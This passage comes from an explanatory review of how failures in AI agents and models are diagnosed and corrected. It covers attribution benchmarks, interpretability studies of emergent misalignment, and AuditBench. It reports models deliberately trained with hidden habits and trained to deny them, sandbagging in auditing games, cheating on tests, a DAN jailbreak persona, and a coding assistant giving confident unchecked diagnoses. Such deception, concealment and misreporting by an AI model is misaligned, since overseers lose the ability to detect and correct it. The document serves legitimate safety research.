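Agent accuracy = (number of runs in which A(p) = A(e)) ÷ N

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that agent accuracy is a coarser measure than step accuracy. Naming the right step also identifies the right agent, but naming step 4 in the shop's run would give the right agent and the wrong step. A step picked at random from this run has a one in eight chance of being the right step and a three in eight chance of belonging to the right agent. The difference usually grows in longer runs, because the same few agents act repeatedly.

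### Collections of failed runs

Most of this research uses *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. In each run, experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles teams of agents automatically, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles. They average 52 steps, and the longest has 130.

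*Who&When Pro* (2026) is much larger, with about 12,000 failed runs that include text, images and video. It plants errors in the runs, so the starting point of each failure is known. This avoids disputes over the labels, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make on their own.

*TraceElephant*, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software. Who&When keeps only each agent's output, whereas TraceElephant also keeps each agent's input and the software needed to run the system again. *MP-Bench*, by In and colleagues, contains 289 runs, and each of its three experts could mark any number of steps in a run as faulty.

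### How the methods work

The simplest method is to give a model the whole trajectory and ask which step caused the failure. Another is to show the model the run one step at a time and ask at each step whether it is the decisive error. In the shop's run, a model that reads everything at once may pick the rejected payment because it is the most conspicuous event, while a model that reads step by step has to notice the mistake at step 3 before any of its consequences have appeared.

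Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, try to avoid both problems by mapping how the steps depend on each other. Their method first links each request to its result and each instruction to the action that carries it out. A language model then adds links wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a price. Next, the model lists suspicious steps. It traces where each problem came from and which later steps adopted, worsened or corrected it. Finally, for each step that could plausibly be the cause, it judges whether a correct action there would have turned the failure into a success. For long runs, the model reads one section in full at a time, alongside summaries of the others.

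In one Who&When run, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent that compared the rankings left it out and counted the film below it instead. DeFA linked the three steps and picked step 16 as the error, as the experts had. When Deng's team removed the links from DeFA's final stage but kept the same list of suspect steps, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

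SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, runs the trajectory through a small open-weight model and, instead of asking the model for an answer, examines its *hidden states*, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token it reads. From a collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step, SOAP finds the main patterns in these numbers. It gives a step a high error score if the step fits a selected group of those patterns poorly. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so a poor fit suggests that something went wrong.

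A step can also look bad because it inherited an earlier mistake, which the paper calls *downstream contamination*. SOAP corrects for this by passing some of the suspicion back:

Corrected score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

Here S(i) is the step's own score, and B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly the model's attention connects each of them to step i. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the shop's run step 3 scores 0.5 and step 7, the rejected payment, scores 0.7, so step 7 looks worse. Attention connects step 3 equally to steps 4 and 7, which score 0.5 and 0.7, so B(3) = 0.6. Only step 8 follows step 7, and it scores 0.2, so B(7) = 0.2. With γ = 0.6, step 3 rises to 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86 and step 7 to 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82, so SOAP selects step 3 as the step that went wrong.

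This correction raised SOAP's step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short Who&When runs. On the long runs, where inherited errors can spread further, it added only about one point (33.3% to 34.5%). SOAP also uses some labels, because its developers chose γ and other settings using runs with marked steps.

ReCast, the method of Jin and colleagues, also uses hidden states but learns from labelled examples, with 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs in its training set. One part of its input measures how far each step departs from the average step of a successful run. Training pushes the representation of the decisive step away from those of other steps, including the step just before it and the earlier step most easily confused with it. ReCast has no explicit formula for passing suspicion back to earlier steps, but it processes the whole run in both directions, so it can take a step's later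 consequences into account.

### Results from 2025 to 2026

Early results were poor. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When, with GPT-4o representing the early period.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step | 16.1% | 1.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, whole run at once | 14.8% | 6.9% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
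| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct question | 50.8% | 25.0% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct question | 52.4% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct question | 42.9% | 28.6% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct question | 46.0% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5, direct question | 50.8% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
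| ReCast with Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% | Jin and colleagues |

On short runs, GPT-4o did no better when given the whole run than a rule that always names the first step. The 2026 models find the decisive step in about half of the short runs and a quarter to two fifths of the long ones. The ranking among these models means little because Zheng's percentages fit test sets of only about 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long runs by one run (11 against 10).

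Across all 184 runs, short and long, DeFA found the right step in 52.7% with the model GLM-5.2, 50.0% with Qwen3.8-Max and 48.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the right agent in 69% to 72%. Seven rival methods using the same three models found the right step in 15% to 44%. But GPT-5.6 Terra found it in about 47% with a plain question, if its scores on short and long runs are combined in the same way. An elaborate procedure therefore seems to have only a small advantage over a stronger model, and with so few runs the difference could be chance. Long runs remain a serious obstacle. DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the right step in only 17.2% of the runs with 33 to 130 steps.

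A model that reads the whole run at once often picks a step close to the one where the agent went wrong. With GLM-5.2, this method identified the exact step in 17.9% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps of it in 68.5%. However, two thirds of these runs have ten steps or fewer, so "within three steps" can cover most of the run, which makes the second figure less useful.

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher. DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 text runs, and ReCast reached 91.4% on 1,251 after training on other runs from the same benchmark. These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work on ordinary failures. A random guess is right in 26% of the runs Jin's team used, compared with 6% of the long Who&When runs. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Models that read the whole run at once found the faulty step in about 70% of cases in Deng's tests and in 21% to 33%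 in Jin's, which used different models and a different selection of runs. Even DeFA named the right type of error, such as an invented fact or a wrong tool call, in at most 41% of the text runs.

Partly reliable diagnoses can still be useful. Deng's team gave DeFA's findings to a system that writes instructions for spreadsheet agents. The agents' success rate on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis of failures.

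### Why asking directly often fails

A model may name the wrong step because it lacks the information to identify the right one, or it may have that information and still give another answer. Zheng's team looked for evidence of the second case in seven small open-weight models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to pick out the decisive step from each model's hidden states. On the short Who&When runs, the probes found the step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the best prompt for each model found it in only 11% to 24%. The paper calls this difference the "knows-but-won't-say gap".

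To check whether the models could use this information, the researchers altered them while they were answering. They identified two groups of attention heads (components that move information between tokens): those that tended to focus on the decisive step, and those that most influenced the answer. Then they pushed the second group's output towards the step the first group had focused on. This raised step accuracy above what any prompt had achieved for all seven models, on both short and long runs, although agent accuracy sometimes fell. So part of the problem, at least in these models, is that information about the decisive step doesn't reach the answer.

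It is unclear how far this explains the failures of larger models. Unlike the prompted models, the probes had learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, and they may have picked up patterns such as where decisive steps usually fall. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Terra already does better on short runs than any of the small models' probes. The study did not examine the internals of a model of that size.

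### Is there always one decisive step?

The definition assumes that people can agree on what the correct action would have been. In the shop's run, one expert may blame the Researcher for misreading the price. Another may mark step 1 because they think the Planner should have asked for the customers' receipts, which show what each customer paid.

MP-Bench suggests that such disagreements are common. Of the steps that at least one of three experts marked as faulty, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it marked them as faulty, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the steps marked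 by the most experts first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from Magentic-One, where random rankings scored 0.13. On CaptainAgent's shorter runs, it scored 0.79, against 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies worked even better.

Ambiguous labels explain only part of the models' difficulty. The MP-Bench experts judged each step separately and were not asked for the earliest decisive one, so they could mark different steps as faulty and still agree on where the trouble began. The people who labelled TraceElephant did have to name one step. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. This agreement is far from perfect, but too high for the question to be meaningless. A model that reasons well will still lose some points because the experts sometimes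 chose another defensible step.

The answer also depends on the rule for choosing the step. Under Jin's definition, step 3 of the shop's run is decisive. The TraceElephant rule takes each agent's duties into account. If the shop had made the Planner responsible for checking amounts, the mistake would still have been recoverable at step 5, and the labellers would blame the Planner for missing it. Both answers are useful for repair, since the shop could correct how the Researcher reads prices and also fix the Planner's check.

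A shortlist may therefore be more useful to an engineer than a single answer. On the CaptainAgent runs in TraceElephant, ReCast's first choice was right 36% of the time, but the right step was among its first five choices 78% of the time. These runs have 20 steps on average, so an engineer with the list would often have much less to read.

### What a run's record must contain

Suppose the shop logged only what its agents wrote. The log would show "€24,900" at step 3 but not the price file. An engineer couldn't tell whether the Researcher had misread the file or the file was wrong, and somebody might have edited the file by the time she looked. Chen, Wang and their colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, gaps like this prevent a developer from reliably finding the decisive step from outputs alone.

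They measured the effect on TraceElephant by hiding parts of the record from a model that could search through it.

| What the model could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% improvement in step accuracy between the first and last rows. This is a relative gain, equal to 13 percentage points. Hiding the inputs lowered accuracy more than hiding the description of the system, which includes the agents' prompts, their tools and the code that connects them.

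For each step, the TraceElephant record contains the agent's identity, its complete input, its output, and every tool call with its arguments, result and status. Chen and colleagues collected the data with a small program between the agents and the model, which copied every request and response without changing the agents. When the investigating model could restart a run at a suspected step and test a correction, step accuracy rose slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. A company that wants to do this later also has to keep access to the same model version, which it may not control.

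Records also have to be kept until someone needs them. In *Between the Commits* (2026), Leith studied the history of a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote for him over several weeks. He lost some of the session transcripts because the software deletes them after 30 days by default. The saved versions of the code could not have replaced them, because they contained no trace of mistakes that Claude fixed before saving. Tests exposed such mistakes in 15 of the 105 coding episodes he could reconstruct.

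### How often coding assistants diagnose correctly

Leith also measured how often Claude was right when it told him why something had gone wrong. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately checked its statements against the code, the transcripts and later events, such as whether a fix aimed at the supposed cause removed the problem. The Anthropic model rated 275 of 308 diagnoses accurate (89.3%, 95% confidence interval 85.3% to 92.3%), and the OpenAI model rated 90.5% accurate. Claude was more reliable when it reported a simple fact (94.3%). Leith checked a sample of the verdicts himself and agreed with 96.6% of those on diagnoses.

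These figures come from one project with one user, and they leave out statements that the checkers couldn't verify. They are also much higher than the Who&When scores because the task is different. A coding assistant can run the program, try a fix and look again before it states a cause, while a model in most attribution tests has only a transcript and must choose one step from it.

Wrong diagnoses can sound just as confident as right ones. When Leith couldn't find a file that Claude had pointed him to, Claude told him it was in its own sandbox, a working area separate from his computer. Shortly afterwards, Claude ran the same command there and got the same "file not found" error. It then suggested, again without checking, that something had wiped the file during a long wait. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had silently failed.

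## What do a model's internals, reasoning and training data reveal about the cause?

A transcript can show that an agent misread a price at step 3, but not why. To find the reason, an engineer can also examine the numbers the model computes as it works, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the examples it learned from. Most experiments with this evidence use a *planted* cause, a defect that researchers give a model to check whether a method can find it. As with the planted errors in Who&When Pro, the results are easy to score but may make the method look better than it is.

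### Splitting activations into features

A model's hidden states are also called *activations*. Each layer produces a list of them for every token, and a single number is hard to read on its own because it usually takes part in many unrelated computations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

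Here a is the list of activations for one token, b is a constant, each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and each f is the strength of that direction at this token. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce a accurately while keeping almost every f at zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs for Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B, one of which describes about 4,000 activations with 64 directions out of roughly 131,000.

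Researchers call each direction a *feature*. In a made-up example, the SAE might break down the activations at the word "mixer" in a customer's message into 4 × "kitchen appliances" plus 2 × "complaints" plus some weaker features. The SAE learns its features without labels, so people interpret them afterwards by reading the passages in which each feature is strongest, or by having another model read them. The resulting name is a guess, and a feature called "complaints" may also respond to something the reader overlooked.

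### From a feature to a bad answer

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used an SAE to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general. They deliberately caused it by continuing GPT-4o's training (*fine-tuning*) on 6,000 examples of wrong advice from a single field. One model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

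To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same 44 prompts and measured the average strength of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most. Fine-tuning changes many things at once, so a feature that rises may not cause the bad behaviour. They therefore tested each one by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model answers. If the feature helps to cause the bad behaviour, adding it should make the original model misbehave, and subtracting it should make the fine-tuned model behave better. Steering too strongly produces nonsense, so they limited the steering strength to a level at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

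Wang and colleagues ended up with ten features. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters and also in prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several others related to sarcasm. The researchers think GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text. In their account, a reckless character makes wrong advice about cars more likely, so training on such advice strengthens that character along with its other habits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features linked to a helpful assistant weakened after training on bad advice. Steering experiments tied these features to good behaviour.

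The toxic persona feature also gave an earlier warning than testing the model's answers. When the researchers mixed bad training examples into good ones, the feature was already more active at 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for, a grading model had little trouble recognising it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. A commercial model goes through much longer and more varied training between versions, so many more features would change for harmless reasons.

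Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open-weight models, again with a planted cause. From the features that had risen most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested bad behaviour. Only 20% of these made a well-behaved model misbehave, and the size of a feature's rise did not predict its effect. The descriptions did help, since in three of the models the chosen features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for random features from the same list.

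One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, whereas fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. This shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in the fine-tuned model, where it may have been much weaker. Subtracting the features that most effectively induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did not reliably remove it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, built a method around this difference between what a feature could do and what it did. It needs only the faulty model, without an earlier version for comparison. The direct way to test a feature is to switch it off, by setting its strength to the average over many ordinary prompts, and see how much less likely the bad answer becomes. Doing this separately for two million features would cost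 too much, so they estimate the effect of all of them from one calculation:

Effect of feature i ≈ −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. The gradient g measures how the loss changes as the activations change, and ā is the average of the activations over many prompts. Suppose a feature has strength 5 at one token and 1 on average, and each extra unit of strength lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.2. The estimated effect is −(−0.2) × (5 − 1) = 0.8. Reducing the feature to its average strength would therefore raise the loss by about 0.8, which cuts the probability of the bad answer to about 45% of its former value. If the same calculation gives 0.1 for a good answer to the same prompt, the feature's score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A feature at its average strength gets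 an effect of zero, even if steering with it would strongly change the answer. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two strengths, and it can be poor when the rate varies.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a model deliberately fine-tuned on false health information. They also applied it to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They don't report the cause of that habit. In both cases they averaged the scores, took the top 100 features and tested each one by steering with it. Steering changed the behaviour with more of these features than with the 100 that differed most between the faulty model and a sound one.

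Adding one feature, which responds to outraged political writing, produced the largest increases in both general misalignment (53%) and undue agreement (40%). An engineer reading the answers would have had little reason to connect incendiary replies with excessive agreement. The shared feature makes a common mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that the same training data or reward produced both habits.

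### Reading the model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and an engineer can read it. In another experiment with a planted cause, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a reward for wrong answers and read its reasoning. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. The retrained models sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy" and "DAN" (Do Anything Now), a character users ask chatbots to play to get round their rules. Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

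This supports the feature-based explanation, because it is a different kind of evidence from a different model. It also makes it more likely that the bad characters existed before the retraining, because a reward is a number, with no text from which the model could have copied a character.

Written reasoning takes no special tools to read, but it can be incomplete or misleading, as Pan and colleagues warned about explanations in general. A model's statements about itself can also change while its behaviour stays the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B hidden habits, such as flattering users or deferring to users who are wrong. Many copies readily admitted their habit when asked. After further training on examples of evasive answers, they rarely admitted it, but all of them still showed the habit more strongly than the untrained model.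 The experiment tested answers, not chains of thought, but training a model to write more acceptable reasoning could similarly change what it writes without changing its behaviour.

OpenAI wrote in its summary of the research on emergent misalignment that it found chains of thought useful for understanding current reasoning models, but "this may not remain true into the future". Many models don't write any reasoning. When it does exist, customers often can't read it, as Claude Code's users found in March 2026.

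### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

If a bad habit has a recognisable sign, an investigator can search the training data for that sign, as OpenAI did when it looked for goblins in the example answers for GPT-5.5. Most habits have no such sign. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced one that arose naturally in OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Before its last stage of training, OLMo 2 refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own but complied about 7% of the time when they ended with a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they usually contain only the harmful request.

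The last stage used 378,341 pairs of answers. In each pair one answer was marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and training moved the model towards the accepted one. Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs in four steps:

1. They collected 150 prompts that showed the behaviour. For each, they had the older version of the model read its own refusal and the newer version's harmful answer, and subtracted the activations for the first from those for the second. The average of these differences is a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
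2. For every training pair, they subtracted the older model's activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted answer.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the direction from step 2 matched the direction from step 1.
4. They changed the 30,000 highest pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the last stage of training.

Removing these pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced them by 78%, to 1.7%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time. A method based on gradients cost $320, and a language model that judged every pair cost $500. Both worked less well than the ranking.

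In the contaminated pairs found, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. AllenAI's data was produced automatically, with GPT-4o grading answers from a pool of 20 models and the highest-scoring answer being accepted. The grading therefore created the bad pairs, and deleting them would not stop the same process from creating more for the next model. Some harmful answers also remained after the repair, so either the ranking had missed some of the responsible pairs or the behaviour had an additional cause.

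*Influence estimates* approximate how much the behaviour would change if a particular example had been missing from training. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, which would take far too much computation. The estimates instead use gradients to compare the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights with the direction that would make the behaviour more likely. The more closely the two match, the more the example probably contributed. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on ordinary training with fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples during training.

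*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested influence methods on reinforcement learning by planting a habit in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten written examples and then through reinforcement learning. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some answers that contained "QZXBT" received a bonus, and a good method should find those answers. In three repeats of the experiment, 38% to 42% of the answers that the influence methods selected had received the bonus, compared with about 9% expected by chance.

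However, Nautiyal also ranked the training steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. This ranking scored 42%, 40% and 39%, beating the best influence method in two of the three repeats. In this kind of training, the model writes four answers to a prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing if all four get the same reward. The planted bonus made the rewards differ, so a large gradient was a sign that a step had changed the model, regardless of what the model had learned. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method, including random guessing, scored within three percentage points of chance.

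These scores gave all answers in a step the same gradient, so they could not tell those answers apart. Nautiyal therefore also measured each answer's gradient separately, which should have been more precise. One method's score then ranged from 0.45 to 0.63 across five trials, where 0.5 is chance, and a second trial on the same model could reverse the result of the first. Retraining gave much clearer results. In a closely matched earlier set-up, leaving out the answers that had received the bonus reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repeats, while leaving out the same number of other answers changed nothing. This is one researcher's work on one small model, but other studies could easily add the same control.

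Some behaviours may not be traceable to a small set of training examples. Nautiyal cites research by Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophancy was spread across a whole set of preference data, so that nobody could filter it out without discarding much of the set. If the data behind GPT-4o's flattery were similar, the flattery would still have been a systematic error, but searching for the responsible examples would have helped OpenAI little.

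Vetter and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment back beyond fine-tuning to the original training text. That text is not public for the four models they studied, so they used one million web documents as a stand-in and ranked them by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top documents matched the behaviour in subject, with many villains and much domination and cruelty, but fine-tuning models on them did not reliably produce misalignment. Misalignment did appear when the models were fine-tuned on the same content after a language model had turned it into questions and answers.

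### Searching for a behaviour nobody has described

In all these cases the investigators knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. An *auditing game* tests investigators at an earlier stage, when they suspect that a model has a hidden problem but don't know what it is. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and another tries to identify it without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two games from 2025. In one, run by researchers at Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective that had been trained into a model. In the other, teams that could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

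Human games need players who don't know the answer, so the same people can't play the same game twice. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator, running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its 56 target models combine 14 planted behaviours with four ways of training them into the model. The agent can always chat with the target, and it gets one other tool in each experiment. It succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

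| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| These three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer. The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent. Without the helper, the agent used these tools poorly, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. One target gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the agent had this target write the next user message, the target wrote as users who claimed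 to work there, and this led the agent to the hidden habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Tools that use the target's internals did worse overall. Five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the targets that were easiest to audit. On targets trained more effectively not to confess, its success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with them than with chat alone. SAEs helped little overall, but they did help on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded on that model in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. With two of the text-based tools, it succeeded in 15 runs on the same model.

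The agent's poor use of the evidence explains part of this. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to shrink as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was not a strong investigator by the standards of late 2026. However, narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, so these planted behaviours may have been easier to detect with tools that read internals than natural ones would be.

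### The dispute over looking inside

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside models. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that it can explain why a model fails, while standard evaluations can detect a failure but can't explain where it came from or suggest a principled repair. Even partial knowledge of the mechanism can rule out some hypotheses about the cause. They add that some failures, such as invented facts, persist as models grow, so developers can't rely on larger models to remove them.

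Orgad and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their field. Prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than methods that act on internals. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, and many lines of research lack decisive evidence that their methods beat simpler ones with little extra effort. Most of the methods also need the model's weights, which the owners of the most capable models do not release. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare every method with ordinary alternatives and show that it leads to a better decision.

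AuditBench does not settle the argument, because it tests whether an agent can name a behaviour, not whether it can explain it. A text-based tool can score best on it and still leave the cause unknown. But there are other methods besides evaluations and the study of internals. OpenAI found the reward signal behind the goblins by comparing the scores of answers with and without them, and Anthropic linked worse code to one line of a prompt by removing that line. Both companies found a cause without having to interpret a model's internal features.

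Interpretability is most useful when a comparison identifies the change that caused a behavior but doesn't explain why it did. Researchers knew that fine-tuning on bad car advice led GPT-4o to suggest bank robbery, because they had done the fine-tuning themselves. The toxic persona feature explains how such advice could have that effect. Its activation also rose when 5% of the data was bad, before the evaluation detected a problem. A developer could use this feature to check a dataset before the model misbehaves, provided that the feature's activation doesn't also rise after harmless training.

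A plausible explanation is easy to produce but can be wrong. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed single facts in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They compared the features that led to each answer before and after the change. The results look persuasive, because features for the Louvre and the Grand Palais disappeared and features for Roman mythology, Caesar and the papacy appeared.

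But when Friedman and Song counted every newly appeared feature, these made up 94% of the features in the average new answer. After they discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about unrelated facts, 14% of the features in the new answer remained. Some prominent features turned up for a dozen unrelated facts, probably because they reflected the editing technique. Ranking features by their influence on the answer, without comparing the two models, was worse at finding features that promoted the new fact, but as good or better at finding those whose removal suppressed the old one. Friedman and Song warn that "a localization can be wrong and still look convincing", and advise against relying on such results for a deployed model without independent checks.

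Some of the most convincing checks in this research changed the suspected cause and ran the model again. Steering can test a feature this way with little compute, though it can push the feature far beyond its natural strength. Retraining on changed data gives better evidence about the data's effect but takes much more compute. Xiao and Aranguri examined in depth only one of the behaviours they found in OLMo 2, because every test meant repeating a whole stage of training.

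Among the published investigations of ChatGPT and Claude described earlier, the goblin case is the only one in which investigators are known to have traced a fault to training examples. OpenAI did this by searching for words. Cherny examined written reasoning in a user's transcripts while investigating the Claude Code complaints. Neither company lists SAEs among the steps that led to its published causes. Orgad and colleagues mention that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude, but auditors look for unknown problems rather than starting from a customer's complaint. Companies may also use these methods without publishing the results.

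The OLMo 2 study comes closest to a product investigation that relied on activations, because the fault arose in ordinary training and retraining confirmed much of the diagnosis. Xiao and Aranguri, who work outside AllenAI, could do the study because AllenAI publishes the model's training data and the versions from before and after each training stage. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish these.

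## How are errors corrected, and do the corrections last?

Xiao and Aranguri corrected OLMo 2 by changing its training data and repeating a stage of its training. A company whose customers are complaining can rarely wait that long, so it usually starts with a quicker fix that acts less directly on the cause. Any correction may later stop working because someone removes it, a change elsewhere in the system overrides it, or the process that created the cause runs again.

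### Rolling back, instructing and filtering

The quickest remedy is often a *rollback*, in which the operator puts an earlier version back into service. The operator can do this without knowing the cause, as long as the trouble began with an update. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o this way in about 24 hours. A rollback undoes everything in the update, so users also lose its improvements, and it doesn't fix errors that have another source. An earlier model would not have helped the kitchen shop, for instance, because it would have read the same outdated page. An error removed by a rollback comes back if developers release the defect again before they understand it.

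An instruction in the system prompt takes minutes to write and applies to every request that includes the prompt. It works as long as it stays in the prompt and the model follows it. For instance, OpenAI's instruction in Codex not to mention goblins left the habit in GPT-5.5's weights. An instruction can also disrupt other behaviour, as Anthropic's length limit did in Claude Code, or make the error itself more common.

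Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found that last problem in small agents that ask needless questions. Their agent sees a one-line request and three items, and must either act on an item or ask a question. When told to send the draft addressed to Sam, for example, the agent often asks which draft the user means, though only one is addressed to Sam. Qwen2.5-3B asked a needless question on 84% of clear requests. A simulated supervisor, which watched only some of the 200 episodes in each run, stepped in 67, 65 and 72 times in three runs. After the researchers told the agent not to ask unnecessary questions, the supervisor stepped in 80, 66 and 82 times.

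Another fault of these agents came from the harness, which left the agent's own question out of its next input. As a result, in 45% to 67% of episodes, three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. Restoring the question eliminated the repetition in both models the researchers retested. When the cause is outside the model, fixing it can be as quick as applying a mitigation, which is a good reason to test the surrounding software first.

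A *filter* is a separate program or model that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks or replaces anything it classifies as bad. The shop could set up a filter in an hour that blocks every reply containing "60 days", but it would miss "two months" and block the correct sentence "the limit was 60 days until March". Better filters make both kinds of mistake less often, but when errors are rare, they can still block more good replies than wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 replies are wrong, and a filter blocks 90% of the wrong replies and 1% of the good ones. It blocks 18 wrong replies and about 100 good ones, so about 85% of the blocked replies are good.

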